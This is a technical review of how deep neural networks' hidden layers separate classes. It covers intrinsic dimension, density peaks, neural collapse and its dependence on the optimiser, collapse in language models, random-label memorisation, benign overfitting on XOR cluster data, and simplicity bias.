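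In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18, while PCA needed about 200 directions to capture 90 per cent of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the points lie on curved surfaces, and that a network can make classes linearly separable without flattening these surfaces.

The early rise in estimated dimension is the most disputed part of the curve, because the true dimension cannot rise between layers. Schulte and Rügamer prove this from the fact that standard layers are Lipschitz functions, which never stretch a distance by more than a fixed factor. Such a function can bend a sheet or squash it into a line, but cannot make it fill a volume. Estimates made separately for each class in ResNet-34 also rise, so mixing classes of different dimension does not explain the discrepancy.

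Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise in estimated dimension, mainly in language models, to the distances between neighbouring points. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If two distances of 1 and 1.2 both grow by 2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to about 1.07, and a ratio closer to one gives a higher estimate. The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions. Schulte and Rügamer found the same link in image networks, and suggest that the estimates reflect this spread instead of dimension.

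An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues fits this explanation well. They brightened each MNIST image by a random amount, the same for every pixel. This gives the data one more way to vary, so it cannot lower their true dimension. Yet the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3, because most of the variance now lay along a single direction. A small network trained on the altered images still reached about 98 per cent accuracy. The estimated dimension rose and then fell across its layers, whereas there had been no such rise with the original images. The early layers probably remove differences in brightness that don't help tell digits apart, which leaves the variance more evenly spread.

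*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also attributes the early rise to stretched data, and reports that on its synthetic data the estimates fall with depth without rising first. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) accepts that an estimate is not the same as the true dimension, and uses the curves to study the geometry of the layers and how sensitive the estimates are to calibration.

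The later fall in the estimates is also ambiguous, because it could reflect either a fall in the true dimension or variance gathering in fewer directions. The effective dimension in the capacity formula avoids this problem because it measures spread by definition, so a layer can raise its true value by stretching the cloud. Cohen and colleagues found that it rose in some intermediate layers before falling.

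### Density peaks and the hierarchy of categories

Capacity and dimension do not show which classes separate first. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) looked for clusters without using the labels. He estimated the density around each point from the distance to its neighbours, then counted a local maximum in density as a peak only if it was too high to be a chance fluctuation.

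In ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, the early layers removed the clusters present in the input, and by layer 34 the data formed a single density peak. At layer 97 there were two peaks, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. This order matches the hierarchy of the categories, and at the output the peaks of related classes are still close together. Doimo found that during training, too, the network separated animals from objects before it separated the finer categories.

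The density estimate uses the intrinsic dimension, so the dispute over dimension affects it too, though probably only to a limited extent. If the number of neighbours is fixed and the same dimension applies to every point, points with closer neighbours always count as denser, whatever the dimension is. An error in the dimension would therefore leave the peaks where they are, but it would change their heights relative to the valleys between them, which might change which ones count as peaks.

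Not every network separates the classes abruptly in its late layers. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the same kind of hierarchy developed more gradually and the peaks appeared by the middle of the network. In Image GPT, which learns without labels to generate images, the peaks did not correspond to ImageNet classes, but images of the same class were often close neighbours in the middle layers.

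Keeping related classes close together lowers capacity. A random grouping may put huskies with ships and wolves with cars, and these groups are harder to separate if huskies and wolves are neighbours. Cohen and colleagues found that correlations between class centres reduce capacity, and that these correlations fall with depth in trained networks. This is compatible with Doimo's hierarchy, since all classes can move apart while related ones stay closer than unrelated ones. The closeness of huskies and wolves would help a classifier that has to separate animals from objects.

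### A constant factor per layer

In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, Su (2023) describes a much simpler pattern that he found with Hangfeng He. At each layer, they measured "separation fuzziness", the scatter of points within classes relative to the separation between class averages. In well-trained networks, each layer multiplied the fuzziness by roughly the same factor, so its logarithm fell in a roughly straight line. If the factor were 0.5, ten layers would reduce the fuzziness to about a thousandth of its initial value. They observed the pattern in several architectures and datasets, including feedforward networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with three variants of gradient descent.

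Part of the apparent conflict with the late jumps in the other measurements comes from the scale. A quantity that doubles at each of ten layers makes about half its total gain at the last, so steady progress on a logarithmic scale looks like a late jump on a linear one. Cohen and colleagues' finding that capacity rises mostly in the last layers may therefore be consistent with growth by a constant factor per layer. Doimo's peaks are harder to compare, because a peak counts only once it passes a threshold, and steady separation below it would go unnoticed.

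The law of data separation is an empirical regularity that still has no general explanation. The University of Basel's *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks* describes a simple mechanical model, developed by Ivan Dokmanić's team, that reproduces the main features of layer-by-layer separation. It also notes that a rigorous mathematical description of deep networks seems beyond current techniques.

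### When separation fails to generalise

A network can separate its training images perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones. Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST after shuffling the labels at random. It reached zero training error, so its last hidden layer had made the arbitrary classes linearly separable, but such a network can only guess the labels of new images. The estimated dimension of its representations rose considerably in the second half of the layers, whereas it fell when the network was trained with the correct labels. In this case the change in dimension revealed memorisation that the training error did not.

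Stronger separation can also be harmful when the labels are correct. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, argue that excessive separation can cause overfitting, because the features that generalise well keep the classes somewhat entangled. Chou and colleagues found that networks with lower effective dimension and utility tend to transfer worse to new classes, though they leave the causes to future work. Both results are relevant to late training, when each class's cloud in the last layer can shrink almost to a single point.

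## Neural collapse: each class converges to a point

In the terminal phase, after the training error reaches zero, the loss keeps falling and the feature vectors keep moving. Papyan and colleagues found that the feature vectors of very different networks move towards the same symmetrical arrangement, and named this process neural collapse.

### The four properties

Let C be the number of classes, μ_c the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and μ_G the average of these class means. The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far feature vectors scatter around their own class mean. It is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images. M is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means μ_c − μ_G, W is the weight matrix of the final step, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Neural collapse consists of four trends:

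| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | Σ_W → 0 | The images of a class converge to their class mean |
| Simplex arrangement | ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ_G‖ → 0, and the cosine between μ_c − μ_G and μ_c′ − μ_G → −1/(C − 1) | The centred class means become equally long and equally far apart |
| Self-duality | ‖Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖ → 0 | Each class's weights point in the same direction as its centred mean |
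| Nearest-mean rule | argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖ | The network chooses the class with the nearest mean |

Multiplying every feature by ten would raise Σ_W a hundredfold without changing how the features are arranged relative to one another. Papyan and colleagues therefore measure variability relative to the spread of the class means, as Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † denotes the pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none), and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

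The value −1/(C − 1) follows from the symmetry. The centred class means add up to zero. If each has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine s, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)s, and setting this to zero gives s = −1/(C − 1). Three class means form an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and four form a regular tetrahedron, 109.5 degrees apart. For ten classes the angle is about 96.4 degrees, and for a thousand it is just above 90 degrees. No arrangement can put all the pairs at a wider angle, because the squared length of the sum would then be negative. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

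In a perfect simplex, the mean for huskies is as far from the mean for wolves as from the mean for ships, so the arrangement of the class means contains no hierarchy of categories. Doimo found related classes still close together at the output of the ResNet-152, so that network had not collapsed completely.

The properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the features have collapsed to a simplex, the maximum-margin classifier also has self-duality and follows the nearest-mean rule. The link between these two is short. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

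‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the centred means all have the same length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest product in the middle term. When the weights point along the centred means, the class with the largest product also gets the highest score.

### The experiments

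Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, combining three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) with seven image sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 and ImageNet). They trained each combination 25 times, or ten times on ImageNet, with a different learning rate each time, and kept the run with the lowest test error in the last epoch (one pass over the training set). They used the same number of training images for every class and added no shifted or mirrored copies.

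Across the 21 combinations, the class means became more nearly equal in length, with more nearly equal angles between them. The weights aligned with the means, and the variability within classes shrank relative to the distances between classes. These changes continued well after the training error reached zero. Training stopped after a finite time, so the measurements show the networks approaching the limit but not reaching it.

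### Why collapse lowers the loss

The most common explanation uses the unconstrained-features model, which Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews. It assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to put any training image anywhere in feature space. The images then drop out of the problem, and the optimiser chooses the feature vectors directly, along with the weights and biases of the final step. One version minimises

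average cross-entropy + (α/2) × average ‖h‖² + (β/2) × ‖W‖²,

where α and β are small positive constants. The penalty on the features stands in for weight decay in the layers that would have produced them.

Suppose two cat images have the feature vectors (2, 0) and (4, 0), and the final step has weights (1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "dog". The losses are 0.0181 and 0.0003, and their average is 0.0092. Moving both images to their midpoint (3, 0) gives each a loss of 0.0025. The average squared length also falls, from 10 to 9. If the vectors were instead (3, 1) and (3, −1), moving them to (3, 0) would not change the loss, because both classes give the second feature a weight of zero, but the average squared length would still fall from 10 to 9.

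For any class and any weights, replacing every feature vector in the class with the class mean never raises the loss and always lowers the penalty, unless the vectors were already identical. The loss doesn't rise because cross-entropy is a convex function of the feature vector, so the loss at the average of several vectors is at most the average of their losses. The penalty falls because the average squared length of the vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance, and the replacement removes the variance. The best solution therefore has no variation within a class.

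Similar trade-offs produce the simplex. A component that all the class means share adds length without helping to tell the classes apart, so the means centre on zero. Weights of a given length separate the classes best when they point along those means. Widening a gap between two classes lowers the loss less when the gap is already wide, so equal gaps are better than a mixture of wide and narrow ones. Kothapalli presents a proof of the symmetry for a related problem in which the vector of class scores has length at most R. With three classes and R = 1, the best scores are 0.82 for the correct class and −0.41 for each of the others, and the three score vectors form an equilateral triangle. Without a limit or penalty, a network could bring the loss towards zero in infinitely many ways, by scaling up any set of scores that ranks the correct class highest.

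An experiment in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) fits this balance between loss and penalty. Rupa multiplied a network's features by 0.3 or by 3, then resumed training with squared-error loss and weight decay. In both cases, the average length of the feature vectors returned to the same value.

### From free features to real networks

The model's main weakness is its assumption that each image's features can move independently. In a real network, features depend on shared weights, so moving one image's features may move those of others. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove that this matters less as certain networks get deeper. Each block in a ResNet or transformer adds a change to its input instead of replacing it. L such blocks can multiply a number by about e² if each multiplies it by 1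 + 2/L, using a weight of 2/L. The sum of the squared weights is then 4/L, which is 0.4 for ten blocks and 0.04 for a hundred. A very deep network can thus move its features almost anywhere with almost no weight-decay penalty, so its best solution approaches that of the unconstrained-features model.

The proof covers networks with one weight matrix in each ResNet block, or in the corresponding part of each transformer block. With two matrices, the penalty on all but the last layer has to weaken as depth grows. Otherwise collapse can fail, as Súkeník and colleagues show with an example dataset. The theorem describes the best solution but does not prove that gradient descent finds it. The researchers' experiments suggest that gradient descent often comes close. Among networks with 2 to 34 blocks, trained for 5,000 epochs on digits, photographs or film reviews, deeper ones collapsed more completely.

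For ResNets, the proof assumes that every class has the same number of training images and that no two images are identical. Within these limits the labels can be arbitrary, because the proof constructs a network in which separate groups of blocks move the training images to their places one at a time. Collapse is therefore the best solution even when the labels are shuffled, although a network can learn nothing about new images from shuffled labels. The theorem explains why training images converge but gives no reason to expect that new images will too.

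### The choice of optimiser

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* that the full pattern also depends on how training applies weight decay. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Standard Adam uses coupled weight decay, adding the weight-decay term to the gradient before this scaling. AdamW instead shrinks the weights in a separate step.

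In a complete collapse, the weight vectors of all the classes add up to zero, because they point to the corners of a simplex. In the cat, dog and ship example from the first section, they add up to (2, 1). The cross-entropy steps of plain gradient descent cannot change this sum, because the changes they make to the weight vectors add up to zero. Only weight decay shrinks it. At the first section's rate of 0.005 per cent per step, less than 1 per cent of the sum remains after 100,000 steps.

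Adam's scaling upsets this cancellation. In the extreme case, every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction depends on the gradient. With ten classes, one class's weight may rise by one step while the other nine each fall by one, so the sum falls by eight steps. Zhao and colleagues prove that, when the features are fixed in a simplex, the sum settles at a nonzero value under decoupled weight decay. With coupled weight decay, the decay term eventually outweighs the gradient of the loss and can reverse the drift, and the sum returns to zero if the learning rate decreases suitably.

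More than 3,900 training runs, mostly with two small image networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, support this account. For each optimiser, the table shows the run whose weights align best with the class means. Lower numbers mean stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | Sum of class weights | Variability within classes | Misalignment of weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
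| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Networks trained with AdamW clustered each class at least as tightly as those trained with the other methods, but their weights did not line up with the class means. A network can therefore have some of the four properties without the others. Zhao and colleagues also found that the nearest-mean rule held whenever training accuracy approached 100 per cent, whether or not the other properties had developed, so the rule is weak evidence of collapse.

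They then gradually shifted weight decay from the AdamW form to the Adam form, keeping the total fixed. The collapse measures improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that generalisation requires the complete pattern. However, the test used MNIST, where accuracy is usually so high that any benefit would be hard to detect.

Long training alone may not be enough either, and in practice networks collapse to varying degrees. In one of Rupa's setups, a network reached 100 per cent training accuracy at epoch 10, but after 600 epochs of cross-entropy training its within-class variability had levelled off well above her threshold for collapse.

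### Collapse on training images and on new ones

Papyan and colleagues connect collapse with better generalisation because test accuracy usually rose during the terminal phase. It rose between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. The largest gain was on STL-10, where DenseNet's accuracy rose from 67.79 to 70.81 per cent. On ImageNet, DenseNet's accuracy fell from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent.

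These figures are weak evidence that collapse caused the gains. Choosing each learning rate by test error in the last epoch favours the later measurement. The learning rate also dropped tenfold twice during training, and a drop within the terminal phase could raise accuracy by itself.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) argue that the debate had mixed up two sets of images. They define train collapse as the convergence of every training image to a single point for its class as the number of training steps grows without limit. For new images from the same distribution, they distinguish two conditions, both of which must hold for every size of training set:

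- **Weak test collapse:** every new image converges to one of C points, possibly the wrong one.
- **Strong test collapse:** every new image converges to the point of its most probable class.

Strong test collapse would guarantee excellent accuracy, but it is unattainable because it would require a network trained on ten images to classify all new images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, since added layers could replace the features with the network's own decision, but that decision could still be wrong. Train collapse does not ensure correct decisions on new images either. Networks can also be accurate without collapse. Those trained for less than one pass over a very large dataset never fit their training images closely enough to collapse, yet they can do as well on new images as networks that collapse.

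Hui and colleagues measured the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between class means in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on five image sets. On training images the ratio usually fell close to zero, though not for VGG on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. On new images it stayed well above zero in every case. The definition of strong test collapse is so demanding that the networks were almost certain not to meet it, so the size of the gap between training and new images is more informative than whether they did.

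They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the variance on new images fell, but the variance on training images rose. The networks that generalised better had therefore collapsed less on their training data. This is partly because training stopped after a finite time and larger training sets take longer to collapse. Even so, lower training variance does not always mean better accuracy.

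### What collapse does to later learning

A network whose features had collapsed on all images would be a poor basis for learning finer distinctions. Suppose it has learned to separate two groups of five classes each and maps every image to one of two points. A new classifier on those features could correctly name at most one class per group, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes could not exceed 20 per cent.

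Hui and colleagues tested a milder version. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to distinguish four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, and saved copies at different stages of training. They then retrained each copy on 10,000 other images to classify all eight kinds separately. Copies with stronger train collapse reached lower accuracy. A small network first trained to distinguish odd digits from even ones showed the same pattern when it was used to classify individual digits.

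The experiments do not isolate collapse as the cause. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer on the coarse labels, which may have made them harder to retrain for reasons other than collapse. The digit test used 100 test images, so each image counts for one percentage point. Hui and colleagues retrained all the weights because linear probes gave much lower accuracy. The results therefore measure how useful the networks were as starting points, not directly what their features contained.

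### The case for a link with generalisation

Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) view collapse more favourably. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, say that Galanti and colleagues' theory shows that collapse helps a classifier generalise to new samples and even to unseen classes. Hui and colleagues reply that these results do not demonstrate test collapse as they define it, which must occur at every finite training set size.

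The two positions are compatible, because features can help without collapsing completely. Suppose that the features of new images in a class have total variance σ² around their mean, and that the mean of another class is at distance D. An image is nearer to the wrong mean only if its feature vector lies at least D/2 from its own class mean in the direction of the other. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, implies that this happens for at most 4σ²/D² of images. If σ² is a hundredth of D², that is at most 4 per cent. This guarantee requires low variance on new images, which low variance on training images does not ensure.

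Gao and colleagues propose an explanation for why accuracy on new images can rise after the training error reaches zero. A training image's margin is its score for the correct class minus its score for another class. They prove that, in the unconstrained-features model, the smallest margin grows without limit as the cross-entropy approaches zero. They also derive an upper bound on the error on new images, and this bound falls as the margins between classes widen. During the terminal phase, the images nearest to a border move away from it and towards their class mean, so the bound can fall while the training error stays at zero.

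This explanation depends on how one measures the margin. Doubling the final weights and biases doubles every margin but changes no labels, so it cannot improve accuracy. The bound assumes a fixed limit on the size of the score differences, which a margin growing without limit would eventually exceed. The explanation therefore works only to the extent that margins grow relative to the overall scale of the scores. It also does not explain the three combinations in which accuracy fell.

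A simplex has the same shape and gives the same training loss whichever class is at each corner. In the same paper, Gao and colleagues trained networks towards simplexes that differed in orientation or in which class was assigned to each corner. All the networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy and almost minimal loss, but their test accuracies differed widely. The geometry of the collapsed training features therefore cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises, so these results count against using the degree of collapse to predict test accuracy.

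### Structure that survives within a class

Even strongly collapsed classes can keep some internal structure. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and trained networks on the merged labels. According to *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023), the features converged towards the merged class means, yet a clustering algorithm could still recover the original classes. This is possible because measures of collapse compare the variation within a class with the distances between classes. If a merged class shrinks to a thousandth of its former size, the two groups inside it may still be distinct from each other.

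Nguyen and Kornblith studied such hidden groups with BREEDS, a set of ImageNet classes arranged in a visual hierarchy. One version has 13 broad classes with four subclasses each. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the broad labels only, then clustered the features of validation images within each broad class and compared the clusters with the subclasses. With the natural hierarchy, the match was better than chance but weak. When they assigned the subclasses to broad classes at random, the match improved greatly, especially in the late layers.

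They suggest that a network learns whatever makes the broad label easiest to predict. If a class contains several breeds of dog, features common to all dogs are enough. If it contains unrelated things, the network may have to recognise each kind separately and then combine them, which keeps them apart in feature space. Subclasses therefore stay most distinct when the label groups them most arbitrarily.

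The recovered groups are also less stable than the scores suggest. Networks from different training runs matched the true subclasses about equally well, but they assigned individual images to clusters very differently. In the last few layers, networks trained with squared-error loss preserved the subclasses less well than those trained with cross-entropy. Earlier layers may keep more variation within classes. In a preliminary experiment with a network of three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues found that the last layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least.

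### Language models

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier, with one class for every token in its vocabulary. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which collapse normally occurs and explains why these models violate all of them.

The classes can form a simplex only if there are few enough of them, because a simplex with C corners needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Wu and Papyan used synthetic children's stories with 29,233 different tokens, but their models' feature vectors had between 64 and 1,024 numbers, too few for a simplex with one corner per token.

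**Balanced classes.** Some tokens are far more common than others. In this collection, the average token occurred about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

Neural collapse requires unambiguous labels, but in language modelling the same text can have several continuations. More than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only about three quarters of those cases. The model computes the same feature vector each time, and that vector cannot converge to both the comma's class mean and another token's. The collapse result of Súkeník and colleagues therefore covers transformers that classify whole texts, such as film reviews, but not ordinary language-model training.

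**Training past zero error.** Ambiguous continuations make zero training error impossible, and developers usually stop after a few passes over the data.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, for between one and ten epochs. They measured variability with a ratio adapted from Galanti and colleagues, which divides the average variance of two classes by the squared distance between their means. This ratio fell with model size and with more training. The class means could not form a simplex, but they spread more evenly over a sphere, and the models' predictions matched the nearest-mean rule more often. The weights did not consistently align with the class means as the models grew.

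Most of these changes accompanied lower loss on new text, but larger models with more training would be expected to improve in both respects. To remove the effect of size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Even spacing of the class means and agreement with the nearest-mean rule each accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in validation loss. Variability within classes accounted for only 19 per cent, with a p-value of 0.0485, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing seven properties. Some link between the geometry and the loss therefore remains at a fixed size, but the evidence linking variability collapse to loss is weak. The test also covered only one small architecture trained for a single epoch.

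## Learning shared structure and memorising examples

Neural collapse is the best solution for the training images even when their labels are random, so we cannot tell from train collapse whether a network has learned what the images of a class have in common. It may have memorised the images, fitting each label separately without learning anything that helps with new ones. Networks usually learn some shared structure and memorise some examples.

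### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks either on the true labels or on labels drawn at random. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels even though they were unrelated to the images. The table gives percentage accuracies for networks trained without weight decay or other regularisation (techniques meant to prevent overfitting).

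| Network and image set | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues did not change the optimiser's settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise, and began to fit them sooner than they did randomly labelled photographs. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

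Even a modest network has enough weights for this. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide. Suppose three images land at z = 1, 2 and 3, with target outputs 1, 0 and 1. Three hidden units compute max(0, z), max(0, z − 1) and max(0, z − 2). The first image activates only the first unit, the second image the first two, and the third image all three, so choosing the output weights one at a time gives 1, −2 and 2. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this method needs 103,072 weights, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

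### What the experiment rules out

The classical explanation of generalisation is limited capacity. If a class of functions is too restricted to fit noise, a function from that class that fits the data probably reflects a real pattern. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the class can fit random labels on average. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so a bound on test error that uses it does not rule out any error rate.

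The same problem affects every bound that depends only on the architecture, the optimiser and the images, because the bound has to hold for both the true and the random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network's training accuracy is 90 percentage points above its test accuracy. The bound must therefore be at least 90 points, which is too loose to be useful for the true labels, where the gap is 14 points.

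Explicit regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet the loss was larger, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but data augmentation alone (training on altered copies of the images) recovered 13 of those 18 points. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, but the other networks still fitted them.

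The experiment does not rule out explanations that involve the true labels or the structure of the data, nor does it show that networks memorise when the labels are true. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a way to measure memorisation. An example's memorisation value is the probability that the network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Averaged over examples and possible training sets, this value equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. The small Inception network's average is therefore about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

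A network trained on random labels may still learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that this training can help the network learn a later task on new images, but can also hurt if the later layers have become too specialised.

### Gradient descent on XOR clusters

Mathematicians can prove what gradient descent learns only for simplified data. One instructive case has four clusters, with centres at m₁, −m₁, m₂ and −m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are perpendicular and equally long. The first two clusters form the positive class and the other two the negative class. This arrangement is called XOR, after the logical function "exclusive or", which also puts opposite corners of a square in the same class.

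A linear score w · x cannot classify all four centres correctly. Its values at m₁ and −m₁ have opposite signs, so it mislabels at least one of the two positive centres, and the same holds for the negative pair. Adding a constant b does not help, because the scores at m₁ and −m₁ then average to b, so b must be positive for both to be positive, but the same argument for the negative pair requires b to be negative.

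The score |m₁ · x| − |m₂ · x| succeeds. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), and |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), so four units are enough:

max(0, m₁ · x) + max(0, −m₁ · x) − max(0, m₂ · x) − max(0, −m₂ · x).

With m₁ = (3, 0) and m₂ = (0, 3), the point (−2.5, 0.5) lies near −m₁. Its score is 7.5 − 1.5 = 6, which correctly puts it in the positive class.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, study whether gradient descent finds such a solution when a small constant share of the training labels are flipped. They surround each centre with Gaussian noise in many dimensions and train the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network. For n training examples, they prove that with high probability:

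- After one step, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its accuracy on new points is close to 50 per cent.
- From a slightly later step (of order n^0.01) until step √n, it still fits every training label, and its error on new points with clean labels is close to zero.

The first step fits all the training data because the noise makes the training points nearly perpendicular to one another, so moving the weights along one example greatly changes its score but barely affects the others. After this step, the network is approximately a linear classifier, which cannot solve XOR. In later steps, the hidden units turn towards the four centres. A unit that is initially active for more examples near m₁ than near −m₁ tends to turn towards m₁, and the flipped labels do not reverse this because most labels are clean. Accuracy on new examples then rises from chance to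 a high level. Such a jump, long after the network has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

The delay depends on how far apart the clusters are. Xu and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Frei and colleagues, in which the centres were further from the origin and the network learned to classify new points perfectly before it had fitted the flipped labels.

Ordinary image data does not come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Together, they require more than n^5.02 dimensions for n training examples, which is over ten billion dimensions for 100 examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 dimensions. The proof also gives no guarantee after step √n of training. It shows that gradient descent can make the same network learn shared structure and memorise noise, but it does not show that networks learn photographs this way.

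### When fitting noise does no harm

Researchers call overfitting benign if a classifier fits noisy training labels perfectly and is still almost as accurate on new data as any classifier could be. Overfitting is catastrophic if accuracy falls to chance, and tempered if it is in between. The XOR network goes from catastrophic to benign overfitting.

The memorised labels do no harm there because the correction for a flipped example is mostly in the direction of that example's own noise. A new point's noise is nearly perpendicular to that direction, so the correction barely changes the point's score. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a similar account by Bartlett and colleagues, in which the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a "spiky" part that fits the noise. In fewer dimensions, the spikes can affect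 more new points. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels look closer to tempered overfitting, since their test error rose as the share of random labels grew.

Label noise also limits how tight classical bounds can be. Suppose a tenth of all labels are wrong in a way that no classifier can predict. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, but its error on new, equally noisy labels is at least 10 per cent, however many examples it was trained on. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that any valid bound on the gap between the two errors must then be at least 10 percentage points.

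### Means and covariances first

Networks learn some kinds of structure earlier than others. According to *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), stochastic gradient descent first learns an essentially linear classifier, then makes it more complex as training continues. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) describes the order in terms of the data, with networks learning the simpler statistics of each class first. The simplest are the mean, which is the average image, and the covariances, which record how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

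Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet-18 with the same initial weights on CIFAR-10 and on three substitutes for it. They then tested every copy on real CIFAR-10 images.

| Substitute training data | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian samples with each class's mean and covariances | About 50 |
| Images from ten generators, one fitted to each class | About 1,000 |
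| More realistic images from a diffusion model | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, means and covariances were enough to match the accuracy reached with real photographs. Two networks can be equally accurate without labelling the same images correctly, so the test is weaker evidence about what each network had learned. The general claim that any such classifier uses increasingly high-order statistics as training progresses is a conjecture.

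A single artificial neuron shows why this order might arise. Refinetti and colleagues expand its gradient in powers of the weights. The lowest term contains only the difference between the class means, and the next adds the covariances. Suppose two classes differ by the same amount in two independent features, but the second feature has nine times the variance within each class. A classifier that uses only the means gives both features equal weight. Using the covariances as well reduces the second feature's weight to a ninth of the first's. The next useful correction comes from fourth-order statistics. The neuron's border between the classes stays flat throughout, so its function does not become more complex as it uses more information about the data.

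XOR data fit this order. Both classes have a mean of zero, so their means can't be used to tell them apart. The classes differ in their covariances, because positive points vary most along m₁ and negative points along m₂. The order is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple predictive features before complex ones.

### Redundant features and the shape of the data

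The XOR theorem concerns data with far more dimensions than examples. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) ask how many examples a network needs when most of the input dimensions are redundant. Their clusters are groups of coordinates rather than groups of inputs. Each of N groups has a hidden sign, +1 or −1, and every coordinate in the group is a noisy copy of that sign. The label can be any function of the N signs. If there are two groups of equal strength and the label is the product of their signs, the inputs again form the four XOR clusters.

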